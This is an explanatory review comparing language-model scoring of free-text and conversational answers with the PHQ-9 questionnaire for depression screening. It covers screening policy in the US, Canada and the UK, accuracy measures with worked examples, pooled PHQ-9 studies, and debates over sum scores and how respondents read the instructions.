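# Free-text and conversational answers compared with validated questionnaires for depression screening

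## Depression screening, the PHQ-9 and free-text answers

Depression screening tests people who have not been identified as depressed, to decide who should have a fuller assessment. The usual test is a short questionnaire with fixed answers, most often the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9). In a newer approach, people describe their state in their own words, in writing or in conversation, and software turns the words into a score. Both approaches aim to detect major depression, which the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, defines by at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest.

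### What screening is for

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) describes screening as a two-step process. A clinic first gives a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to patients not already identified as possibly depressed. A clinician then assesses those who score at or above the cut-off to determine whether they meet the diagnostic criteria. Only this assessment yields a diagnosis. A high score cannot show, for example, whether a depressive episode is part of major depression or bipolar disorder.

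In monitoring, a clinician repeats the questionnaire with someone already in treatment and looks for change within that person, to see whether the symptoms are improving or returning. The same questionnaire can be acceptable for monitoring but not for screening, or the reverse. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the English health service, recommends the PHQ-9 among other questionnaires for assessing severity and response to treatment, according to the evidence map in the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026). The committee recommends against screening.

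Negeri and colleagues excluded patients from psychiatric settings and anyone already identified as having symptoms, because they would not be screened in practice. Research on free text has often recruited the kinds of people they excluded. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) recruited about a thousand people online, roughly half of them because they reported a current diagnosis of depression or generalised anxiety disorder. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) studied users of Ash, an AI mental health tool, who had by definition sought help. Studies of such samples can show that words carry information about depression, but they are weaker evidence of how well a test would work for screening patients in a waiting room.

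### Which countries recommend it

The United States recommends depression screening for adults, while Canada and the United Kingdom do not. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) gives screening a grade B, meaning moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. The recommendation covers all adults without a diagnosed mental disorder or recognisable signs of depression, including older people and those who are pregnant or have recently given birth. Most American insurers must cover services graded A or B without charging patients.

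The US health department has since named eight new members to the task force that issued that grade (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). In November 2026 the task force held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025 (AcademyHealth, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*, 2026). The agenda included perinatal depression but not screening of adults in general, and the 2023 grade stands.

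In October 2025, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* made a strong recommendation against screening all adults using a questionnaire with a cut-off score, including adults at elevated risk. The recommendation does not apply to people with a history of mental disorder or a clinical suspicion of one. The task force's clinician summary, *Depression in Adults (update)*, describes the evidence as three randomised trials that isolated the effect of screening. The participants were American patients with acute coronary syndrome, British patients with osteoarthritis and Chinese mothers two months after birth. The trials showed little or no difference in depressive symptoms, or gave very uncertain results. *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* (Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues, 2022) had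 already conditionally recommended against questionnaire screening in pregnancy and the year after it.

The Canadian body's mandate ended on 31 March 2026, according to its *Archived Content* notice. In June the government launched a replacement, which the Public Health Agency of Canada announced in *New National Advisory Committee to support preventive health care in Canada* (2026).

The UK National Screening Committee's *Depression* page lists four reasons for not screening: the test would wrongly flag many people, and it is unclear whether screening would reduce the harm depression does, whether treating milder depression prevents more severe depression, and how well British services identify and manage depression now. The 2026 evidence map found only three relevant studies since the last review. The largest, from Taiwan, compared nearly five million adults who had answered a two-question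 screen at a health check with an equal number who had not. The screened group started treatment for depression at a 63% higher rate and had a 7% lower risk of psychiatric hospitalisation, with no difference in suicide. The study was observational, and people who attend health checks may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical weighting misses. A randomised trial in 1,500 American heart patients found the same change in quality-adjusted life-years whether or not patients had been screened.

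On this basis, the map advised against further review, and the UK National Screening Committee invited comments on that conclusion until 3 August in *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026). According to its *Minutes published of UK NSC June 2026 meeting* (2026), the committee had also reaffirmed its advice against screening for mental health conditions during and after pregnancy, because the available tests do not predict illness well.

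The three countries disagree mainly over what would count as evidence of benefit. The American reviewers considered the accuracy of the tests together with the benefits of treatment, and their recommendation assumes that people who screen positive then get a proper assessment and care. The Canadians wanted trials showing a benefit from screening itself. Only the first of the four British objections concerns the quality of the test, so even software that interpreted free-text answers with perfect accuracy would not address the other three.

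### What the PHQ-9 asks

The PHQ-9 opens with a single stem: how often, over the last two weeks, have the following problems bothered you? Nine problems follow, one for each DSM symptom:

1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
2. feeling down, depressed or hopeless
3. trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much
4. tiredness or lack of energy
5. poor appetite, or overeating
6. feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure
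7. trouble concentrating
8. moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
9. thoughts of being better off dead, or of self-harm

Each of the PHQ-9's nine items has the same four answers: "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) and "nearly every day" (3). The total runs from 0 to 27. By convention, 0 to 4 is minimal, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 or more severe. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. A final question, which doesn't count towards the total, asks how difficult the reported problems have made it to work, look after things at home or get along with other people. Many studies use the PHQ-8 instead, which drops the ninth item and runs from 0 to 24.

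The PHQ-9 total adds up how often symptoms occur, regardless of which symptoms they are, so someone can score 10 without meeting the DSM definition. For example, a person who reports poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite, low self-worth and poor concentration on more than half the days scores 10 and screens positive, but cannot meet the definition if they have neither low mood nor loss of interest. Someone with eight symptoms on several days and a ninth on more than half the days also scores 10.

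### Three kinds of free text

Elicited text is what people write when someone asks them an open question about their mental state. A person asked to describe the past two weeks might write, "Flat, mostly. I've stopped cooking and I let my sister's calls ring out." (This example and the two below are invented.) The answer can be shorter than a paragraph. Gu and colleagues compared four formats: picking words from a list, writing single words, writing phrases, and writing a full text.

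An interview transcript records a person's spoken answers to a clinician, a researcher or a machine. A woman asked how she has been sleeping might answer, "Um, badly, I wake at four and that's it, I'm up." The most heavily used collection of such transcripts is DAIC-WOZ, in which a hidden human operates an animated interviewer that asks each participant a fixed set of questions. Every transcript comes with the participant's PHQ-8 score.

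Naturalistic text is language that people produced for a purpose other than screening, such as a social media post or a chat with an AI system. For example, someone who wants help with an email might write, "Can you help me write to my boss? I've missed the deadline again and I can't face opening the laptop." This may be a sign of depression, but it could also reflect a bad week or an unreasonable boss.

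Tieleman and colleagues separate naturalistic language from language produced in formal assessments, a group that includes both interviews and elicited language. They conclude that a score computed from assessment language mostly duplicates what the clinician already has, because a rating or questionnaire score usually accompanies it. An estimate from naturalistic language adds information because that language comes with no score. This reasoning holds for interviews in a clinic, but less well for written answers, since a service could ask the open question and skip the questionnaire.

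### How software turns words into a score

The oldest of the three methods still in wide use begins by converting text into numbers. A language model represents each answer as an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Modern models take context into account, so that "down" gets different numbers in "I feel down" and "I sat down". Earlier techniques gave a word the same numbers wherever it stood. The researcher then fits a regression on people who supplied both a text and a questionnaire score. If the numbers for one person are x₁ to xₖ, the predicted score is

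b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

and the fitting consists of finding the weights b that bring predictions closest to the questionnaire totals. With so many weights a regression can memorise its own sample, so the figures that matter come from people it has never seen. Gu and colleagues went further than most here: they fitted their models on 963 people, publicly registered the finished models, and only then tested them on 145 new participants.

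Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Tieleman and colleagues took Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, and made it output a single number instead of the next word. They then trained it until that number came close to the PHQ-9 totals of users whose conversations it had processed. This takes many examples, so the team expanded its set of 3,111 users with real questionnaire scores, few of them at the low end, to 5,524 with pseudo-labels, which are a model's estimates of how users would have scored, treated as real scores in training. Some pseudo-labels came from Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, and others from earlier versions of the model being trained.

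The third method needs no training on questionnaire data. A researcher gives a general model the text, asks it to answer each PHQ-9 item as the person would, and adds up the answers. The score comes from a language-model rater, which consists of the model, the instruction, the answer format and the scoring rule. Changing any of these makes a different rater. The scoring rule matters because people rarely cover all nine symptoms unprompted. If a man never mentions his appetite, the rater can score the item 0, guess from the rest, or leave it blank, and over several such items the choice can determine whether his total reaches the cut-off.

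A regression or fine-tuned model is also fitted to real totals, so its estimates reflect roughly where people like those in its sample fall on the scale. A prompted model's estimates are based only on its general knowledge, so it may rank people well and still place them all too high or too low.

### The measures used to judge a score

Accuracy figures compare a test with a reference standard, the judgement taken as correct, which for depression is ideally a diagnostic interview. Negeri and colleagues distinguish semistructured interviews, in which a trained clinician follows normal diagnostic practice as closely as research allows, from fully structured ones, which a lay interviewer reads out without exercising judgement. A third instrument, the MINI, is a brief, fully structured interview that is deliberately over-inclusive. The choice of interview changes who counts as a case and therefore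 affects every figure below.

The Canadian task force worked out what would happen if 100 adults took the PHQ-9 with a cut-off of 10, assuming that 11 of them had major depression:

| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 9 of 11, or 82%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears: 76 of 89, or 85%. (Whole people make coarse fractions. The pooled sensitivity in Negeri and colleagues' analysis, 85%, would put 9.35 of the 11 above the cut-off.)

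Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 9 of 22, or 41%. Unlike the other two, it depends directly on how common the condition is. With prevalence p,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A test with 85% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 85% when half the people tested are depressed, but only 23% when one in twenty is. The British evidence map gives a range of 10 to 32% for such questionnaires in the general population. A high predictive value in a sample of people seeking help is therefore a poor guide to how a test would perform in screening.

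The AUC does not depend on a single cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The 11 cases and 89 non-cases in the table form 11 × 89 = 979 pairs. If we use only which side of the cut-off each person falls on, the case ranks above the non-case in 9 × 76 = 684 pairs and ties in 269. Counting each tie as half gives 818.5 out of 979, or 0.84. The full scores would break most of the ties.

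Kappa measures agreement between two classifications after correcting for chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, the PHQ-9 and the interview agree on 85 of 100 people, but they would agree on about 72 by chance, so kappa is 0.47. The correction is needed because a test that classified everyone as not depressed would agree with the interview on 89 people, more than the PHQ-9 does, but would detect no cases and have a kappa of 0.

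Researchers comparing two sets of scores mostly report the correlation, r, which is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of variation the two sets have in common, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unaccounted for. The mean absolute error is the average distance in points between predicted and actual scores. It can be large even when the correlation is high. If three people have PHQ-9 totals of 6, 12 and 18, and software predicts 11, 17 and 23, the correlation is 1, but the mean absolute error is 5 points and the first person becomes a positive screen. The software has ranked the three people correctly but scored them all too high, which is a failure of calibration. A small error can also mislead. In a group whose scores hardly vary, software that predicted the group's average for everyone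 would have a small error without distinguishing one person from another.

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. It can mean agreement among the items of a questionnaire (internal consistency), between two occasions (test–retest) or between two raters, such as two clinicians or two runs of the same language model. Validity is whether the score reflects depression. Content validity is how completely a measure covers the condition. Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing, and discriminant validity is the ability to separate depression from related conditions such as anxiety. Incremental validity is what a measure adds to those already available.

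Not all authors use these terms the same way. Gu and colleagues call agreement with a rating scale "concurrent (criterion) validity" and list accuracy in a new sample under reliability. By the definitions above, both are convergent validity. The word "criterion" suggests that the rating scale is a standard of truth, when it is another fallible measure.

### Copy or rival

A language-based score can be meant to reproduce the PHQ-9 total or to compete with the PHQ-9 as a measure of depression. A score that reproduces the total is convenient when people don't complete the questionnaire. Tieleman and colleagues, for example, want estimates for people who stop filling in forms but keep talking to an app. Such a score can be tested by how closely it matches the PHQ-9. A competing measure has to detect or measure depression at least as well as the PHQ-9 does, and agreement with the questionnaire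 cannot establish that. If a user ticks "not at all" nine times and then writes at length about despair, a high language-based score would be counted as an error in a study of agreement, even though the questionnaire may be wrong.

A scale's reliability limits how well free-text answers can predict its scores, because random noise can't be predicted. Gu and colleagues treat the reliability itself as the upper limit. In classical test theory the limit is somewhat higher, the square root of the reliability, so a scale with a reliability of 0.80 can correlate at most 0.89 with a perfect measure of what it measures. A text-based score that correlates with the questionnaire at close to that limit has captured nearly all of the questionnaire's stable content, including its blind spots.

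Screening software that copies the PHQ-9 also adds its own errors to the questionnaire's. Suppose the software flags 90% of the people whose PHQ-9 score is 10 or more and clears 90% of the rest, and its mistakes are unrelated to who is depressed. If the PHQ-9 has 85% sensitivity and specificity against a diagnosis of depression, the software has 78% for both. In a population where 11% are depressed, the share of flagged people who have depression drops from 41% with the PHQ-9 to 30% with the software.

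That argument depends heavily on the assumption about the mistakes, which could be wrong in a way that favours the software. A model trained to copy the scores from thousands of questionnaires cannot learn the random errors in any one of them, so its estimate for a given person might be closer to the truth than that person's own questionnaire score. To find out, researchers need to compare the two measures with something independent of both, such as a diagnostic interview, or at least data on events such as sick leave and healthcare visits, which Gu and colleagues also collected.

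## How well the PHQ-9 measures depression

Most language-based methods are designed to predict the PHQ-9 total, and any alternative measure would have to outperform the questionnaire. Researchers usually call the PHQ-9 "validated", meaning there is evidence that its scores are repeatable and relate as expected to diagnoses, disability and other scales. That evidence comes from particular patients and comparisons, and it supports some uses of the score better than others.

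### The original study

The PHQ-9's developers published the first validation study in 2001. They had adapted the questionnaire from PRIME-MD, an instrument for diagnosing common mental disorders, so that patients could complete it alone. Between 1997 and 1999 they collected answers from 6,000 patients, half at eight primary care clinics and half at seven obstetrics and gynaecology clinics. To limit selection bias, each clinic approached either consecutive patients or every nth patient.

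Only 580 of the 6,000 patients had a diagnostic interview, and all 580 were from primary care. A clinical psychologist or one of three senior psychiatric social workers telephoned them within 48 hours, without knowing the patients' questionnaire results. The interviewers diagnosed major depression in 41 people and a milder depressive disorder in 65, and found no depressive disorder in the other 474. Their diagnostic questions came from PRIME-MD, as did the questionnaire, so this shared origin may explain some of the agreement between the two.

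The developers measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.89 in the primary care sample and 0.86 in the other. In its standardised form, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine items, an alpha of 0.89 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.47. People who report one symptom therefore tend to report the others, but the items don't simply repeat one another.

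To test repeatability, the telephone interviewers asked about the nine symptoms again, with the same four answer choices. The two total scores correlated at 0.84, and their averages were almost identical (5.08 and 5.03). The switch from paper to telephone probably lowered the correlation, while patients' memory of their earlier answers probably raised it. *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder* gives a lower figure, 0.74, for 54 psychiatric hospital patients who repeated the questionnaire after a longer interval of two weeks. Some of their scores may have changed because their depression got better or worse.

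Even a correlation of 0.84 leaves a fair amount of error in one person's score. The averages and spreads in the 2001 study imply a standard deviation of about 5.8 points across the 580 patients. The standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a person's score and the average they would get over many repetitions, is then 5.8 × √(1 − 0.84), or 2.3 points. The error probably varies along the scale, but a patient who scores 9 could easily score higher than one who scores 11 if both answered again on another day. If the errors follow a normal distribution, software that estimated everyone's true average perfectly would still miss their actual totals by nearly 2 points on average.

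The developers set the severity boundaries at 5, 10, 15 and 20 partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember, and found that other boundaries made little difference to how the scores related to disability. Judged against the interviews, a cut-off of 10 had 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity. A cut-off of 9 had 95% sensitivity and 84% specificity, and a cut-off of 15 had 68% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

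These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 41 cases of major depression. Of those 41 people, 36 scored 10 or more, which gives a sensitivity of 88%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. Another 67 people scored 10 or more without having major depression, but about half of these false positives (34) had the milder depressive disorder.

The PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.95. Five mental health questions from a general health survey, completed by the same patients, had an AUC of 0.93. A short measure of general distress therefore ranked these patients almost as well as nine questions based on the DSM criteria, which is a reason to be cautious about how specific the PHQ-9 is to depression.

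The study also tested whether PHQ-9 scores were related to other aspects of patients' lives, as a measure of depression should be. In primary care, people in the lowest severity band reported 2.4 days of disability in the previous three months, and those in the highest reported 28.1. The PHQ-9 correlated at 0.73 with the survey's mental health scale but only 0.33 with its pain scale. Patients reported all of these measures themselves, mostly at the same visit, so a tendency to answer gloomily would have strengthened the correlations. Because the developers measured each patient at essentially one time, they could not show that scores fall as people recover, which matters for monitoring.

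### Pooling the studies

Many groups have since compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews, but their published results are hard to combine. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019), in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, cite a 2015 meta-analysis in which sensitivity sometimes rose as the cut-off rose. That cannot happen within one group of patients, because raising the cut-off never identifies more cases. Researchers had probably reported the cut-offs that worked best in their own samples, so the pooled figure for each cut-off came from a different set of studies, those in which it had performed well.

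Levis and colleagues therefore asked the original researchers for their raw data and obtained it for 17,357 people from 58 studies. This let them calculate accuracy at every cut-off from 5 to 15 in each study. At a cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 88% and specificity 85% against semi-structured interviews, which rely on a trained clinician's judgement.

Negeri and colleagues updated this analysis with studies published up to May 2018, which brought the total to 100 studies and 44,503 people, 4,541 of them with major depression. In the 47 studies that used semi-structured interviews, with 11,234 participants, sensitivity was 85% (confidence interval 79 to 89%) and specificity was 85% (82 to 87%). People often quote these figures alongside the size of the full sample, rather than that of the smaller group they come from. Among people known not to have a mental health diagnosis or treatment already,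 the group a clinic would screen, sensitivity was the same and specificity was higher, at 89%. Accuracy varied a good deal between studies, so a clinic that adopts the PHQ-9 could see results well outside the confidence intervals.

The results also depended on the type of interview. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

| PHQ-9 cut-off | Semi-structured interview | Fully structured interview | MINI |
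|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92 / 74 | 77 / 81 | 85 / 80 |
| 10 | 85 / 85 | 64 / 88 | 74 / 89 |
| 12 | 75 / 90 | 52 / 93 | 61 / 93 |
| 15 | 52 / 96 | 32 / 97 | 40 / 97 |

### Why accuracy depends on the interview

At a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9's sensitivity is 21 percentage points lower when measured against fully structured interviews than against semi-structured ones, although its specificity is slightly higher. A person diagnosed with depression in one kind of interview may not be diagnosed in the other.

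In a fully structured interview, the interviewer follows a script and cannot rephrase a question or follow up an odd answer. Levis and colleagues found in earlier work that these interviews diagnose major depression more often than semi-structured interviews do in people with few symptoms, and less often in people with many. People with few symptoms tend to have low PHQ-9 scores, so each extra diagnosis among them counts as a case that the questionnaire missed.

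A small number of extra diagnoses is enough to produce the drop. Suppose a clinician finds 100 cases of major depression among 1,000 people, 85 of whom score 10 or more. A scripted interview then identifies the same 100 cases and 33 more, all with scores below 10. The PHQ-9 now detects 85 of 133 cases, and its sensitivity falls from 85% to 64%. Specificity hardly moves, because taking 33 people out of a group of 900 makes little difference to it. (Real scripted interviews also miss some people with high scores, which this example leaves out.)

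The MINI is over-inclusive and produced about twice as many depression diagnoses as other fully structured interviews at the same level of symptoms. The PHQ-9's sensitivity against the MINI falls between its sensitivity against semi-structured interviews and against other fully structured interviews.

Negeri and colleagues give most weight to semi-structured interviews because they come closest to ordinary diagnostic practice, though clinicians who use them don't always agree. Accuracy figures from separate studies are therefore not directly comparable. If one study tests language-based software against the MINI and reports a sensitivity of 80%, and another tests the PHQ-9 against a clinician's interview and reports 85%, the software is not necessarily less sensitive. A fair comparison requires giving both tests to the same people and checking the results against the same interview.

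Accuracy also depends on the setting. In a psychiatric clinic, where most patients have some kind of distress, a cut-off of 10 detected 47 of the 50 people in a current depressive episode but ruled out only 51 of the 103 others (*Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care*). The best cut-off may also vary by language version. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* (2026) used a cut-off of 12 because Icelandic validation studies had favoured 11 or 12, but cites recent work elsewhere that suggests 8.

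### The diagnostic algorithm

A second way to score the PHQ-9 is a diagnostic algorithm modeled on the DSM definition. A person is positive only if they have at least five symptoms "more than half the days" or more often, and one of the five is low mood or loss of interest. In a variant the developers used in 2001, thoughts of death or self-harm count toward the five at any frequency.

The algorithm without the variant requires at least five answers worth at least 2 points each, so everyone it flags also reaches the usual cut-off of 10. He, Levis and colleagues (2020), in *The Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) Algorithm for Screening*, compared the two rules in 54 studies with 16,688 participants. Against semi-structured interviews, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 95%, and the variant had a sensitivity of 61% and the same specificity. A cut-off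 of 10 had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86% in the same data.

The algorithm is the rule closest to the DSM definition, yet it misses about 40% of the people who meet that definition. One likely reason is that it needs five separate answers to pass a threshold, so a single understated answer can change the result. Suppose a man reports low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration nearly every day, and loss of interest, poor appetite and low self-worth on several days. His total is 15, well above the cut-off, but only four of his answers count towards the algorithm. An interviewer who asked him what he still enjoys might well find the fifth symptom.

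The developers had already loosened the rule for this reason. When they required symptoms "nearly every day", sensitivity was only 37%. Accepting "more than half the days" raised it to 73%, with a specificity of 94%. They chose this threshold and measured its accuracy in the same patients, which tends to overstate accuracy. The pooled sensitivity of the variant has been lower.

The algorithm seems to be roughly as accurate as a high cut-off. In the data that Negeri and colleagues pooled, a cut-off of 14 had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 94%, and a cut-off of 15 had 52% and 96%. The algorithm's figures fall between these. A clinic can lower a cut-off to find more cases, but it cannot adjust the algorithm.

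Neither rule is enough for a diagnosis. As He and colleagues point out, the PHQ-9 leaves out parts of a diagnostic interview, such as medical conditions that cause similar symptoms and the history a clinician needs to tell one disorder from another. Both rules also leave out the questionnaire's final question, about how much difficulty the symptoms cause.

### What a positive screen means

If 100 of 1,000 people have major depression (10%, close to the rate in the pooled studies), a cut-off of 10 with 85% sensitivity finds 85 of them and misses 15. With 85% specificity, it also flags 135 of the 900 people who don't have major depression. Of the 220 people who screen positive, 85 (39%) have major depression.

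The table applies the pooled figures for semi-structured interviews to the same 1,000 people under other scoring rules.

| Rule | Cases found | Cases missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 8 | 92 | 8 | 234 | 28% |
| Cut-off of 10 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 39% |
| Cut-off of 12 | 75 | 25 | 90 | 45% |
| Cut-off of 15 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 59% |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 57 | 43 | 45 | 56% |

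If specificity is 89%, as it was among people without an existing diagnosis or treatment, a cut-off of 10 wrongly flags 99 people instead of 135, and the share of flagged people who have major depression rises to only 46%.

A positive screen needs a follow-up assessment because a score of 10 or more raises the chance of major depression from 10% to just 39%, which is too low to justify treatment on the score alone. The clinician also has to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and past episodes of mania. A score below 10 is more informative, since about 2% of people who screen negative (15 of 780) have major depression.

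No cut-off in the table is inherently correct. Ten is the standard because it gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to choose a cut-off that way. A missed case and an unnecessary assessment do different kinds of harm, and every assessment uses staff time that could have gone into treatment. Ideally, trials would show which cut-off leaves patients better off. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial comparing PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 screening with no screening. It used a cut-off of 10 in heart patients, and only 7% screened positive. With fewer than 40 positive screens in each intervention group, the trial provided little evidence on whether 10 was the right cut-off.

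Surveys often report the share of people who score 10 or more as though it were the share with depression. In the example it is 22%, more than twice the true figure. With prevalence p, the share who screen positive is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 85% and 5% of the population is depressed, the survey will count 18.5% as depressed, nearly four times the true prevalence. Missed cases and false positives cancel out only when half the population is depressed. Below that, the survey overstates prevalence, and by more as depression becomes rarer. Software that copies the PHQ-9 and then counts depressed users would have the same problem.

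Researchers can turn the formula round to estimate prevalence from the share who screen positive:

p = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 22% of people screen positive and sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, the correction gives the true prevalence of 10%. But if specificity in that population is 89%, the same 22% implies a prevalence of 15%. Because sensitivity and specificity vary between populations, the corrected figure can be wrong. Interviewing at least a sample of people is a safer way to estimate how many have major depression.

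### Whether the total measures one thing

The PHQ-9 total gives all nine problems equal weight, so people can reach a score of 10 in 18,351 different ways. Psychologists have long disputed whether people with the same total have the same amount of the same thing. The dispute also applies to language-based scores, because many of them are designed to predict the PHQ-9 total.

High internal consistency doesn't show that the PHQ-9's total score measures a single thing. Suppose nine items formed two unrelated groups, one of five and one of four, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and none between them. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, would still be 0.83.

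Factor analysis addresses the question more directly by looking for the smallest number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain the correlations among the items. Some researchers have found that one factor is enough for the PHQ-9. Others separate a bodily factor (sleep, tiredness and appetite) from a factor for mood and thinking that covers the other six items. A third approach, the bifactor model, has a general factor that affects every item and a narrower factor for each of the two groups of items.

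Researchers from the collaboration that produced the pooled accuracy analyses compared all three models in 41 studies that had used the same semi-structured interview. The bifactor model fitted best, but the two factors in the two-factor model correlated at 0.89, so people with more bodily symptoms nearly always had more of the others too. Statistically, the PHQ-9 is therefore close to one-dimensional, though not purely so.

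Critics object that a total score hides differences in symptoms. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, point out that 227 combinations of the nine DSM symptoms meet the definition of depression if each symptom is counted as present or absent. Several symptoms include opposites, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much, and counting these separately gives roughly 1,000 combinations. Two people can meet the definition without having any symptoms in common. The same two researchers found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 depressed patients, according to an article in The Psychologist.

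Fried and Nesse also collect evidence that individual symptoms have different causes and effects. In one set of studies, people mostly reported low mood and guilt after a romantic breakup, whereas chronic stress was associated with tiredness and oversleeping. Among 3,703 depressed outpatients, sad mood accounted for 20.9% of the explained variation in impaired functioning, and oversleeping for 0.9%. Two patients with the same total score can therefore differ greatly in how well they manage day to day.

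Symptoms can also cause one another. Poor sleep leads to tiredness, poor concentration and low mood, so one problem may add points to several items. Antidepressants complicate monitoring because their side effects include insomnia, fatigue and changes in appetite, which could keep a patient's total score high even as their mood improves.

Fried and Nesse accept that a total score carries some information about how unwell someone is in general, but they object that it is a rough approximation and that researchers treat it as more. In *Depression scales are not unidimensional or measurement invariant*, a comment on a later study of his, Fried distinguishes two ways of reading a total. On a reflective reading, the symptoms indicate an underlying disorder that causes them, as spots indicate measles. On a formative reading, the total is only an index of how many problems a person has. Such an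 index is still useful, because people with more problems are probably doing worse, but it gives no reason to believe that the problems have a common cause.

The best-known recent defence of total scores, which is not specific to depression, is *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024). Sijtsma and colleagues argue against replacing simple sums with estimates from statistical models. They point out that in many of those models, the higher a person's total, the more likely that person is to be above any given level of the underlying trait. They add that the value of sums ultimately comes from predicting events that matter in practice.

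The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Denny Borsboom, one of the three defenders, was also an author of the later study that Fried was discussing. The mathematical result concerns models that assume there is an underlying trait to measure, and critics doubt that assumption for depression. In a reply titled *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, McNeish (2024) raises no major objection to the mathematics but questions whether totals will improve research in practice. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, suggest that better teaching could help researchers use the statistical models as a first step towards using scores responsibly.

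For screening, this can partly be tested. If the simple total throws away useful information, a score that weights the items differently should detect depression better. The comparison of factor models tested this by fitting the three models in 24 of the studies and then applying them to 4,252 people in the other 17. The simple total had an AUC of 0.890, and the weighted scores had AUCs of 0.896 to 0.898. The weighted scores correlated above 0.97 with the total, so they had little room to do better.

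This answers only part of the criticism. All three models use the same nine answers and assume that general factors lie behind them, so the test can't show whether other information about a patient would improve detection. The test also covers only detection. A clinician who wants to know why someone is depressed, or whether a drug has lifted their mood while disturbing their sleep, needs the individual answers. Training software only to predict the total doesn't require it to distinguish between those answers.

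## What each way of asking captures and misses

A depression score depends on which symptoms come up and how people choose their answers. The PHQ-9 lists the same nine problems for everyone, but people interpret its instructions differently. An open question lets people choose what to mention, so some symptoms never come up.

### How people read the instructions

The PHQ-9 asks how often each problem has "bothered" a person, but its answer choices mention only days. Read literally, the question is about the days a symptom was troubling, which may be fewer than the days it was present.

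In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) tested which reading people use. They surveyed 503 American adults online and a clinical sample of 349 people who had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8. After completing a version of the PHQ-8, participants imagined a week in which they overslept nearly every day but were comfortable with it. They then answered the item on sleeping too much as they would in that situation.

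The literal answer is 0, because the oversleeping never bothered them. In the online sample, 54.7% chose 0 and 40% chose 3, the maximum. In the clinical sample, 15.5% chose 0 and 75.1% chose 3. The same week of sleep could therefore add 0 or 3 points to a person's total, depending on how they read "bothered".

When asked how they had answered the questionnaire they had just completed, only 21.3% of the online sample and 11.7% of the clinical sample said they had gone by how often the problems bothered them, as instructed. Almost half of each sample had gone by how often the problems occurred, and the rest had considered both. After participants had thought about the difference, they were asked how they would answer in future. Going by how often the problems bothered them was still the least popular choice, at 22.3% and 9.9%, so careless reading doesn't fully explain the result.

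Panayiotou and colleagues count "both" (frequency and bother) as a misinterpretation, which seems strict. Someone who counts the days on which a problem bothered them could fairly say they considered both. Considering frequency alone departs more clearly from the instructions, and 47% of each sample did that.

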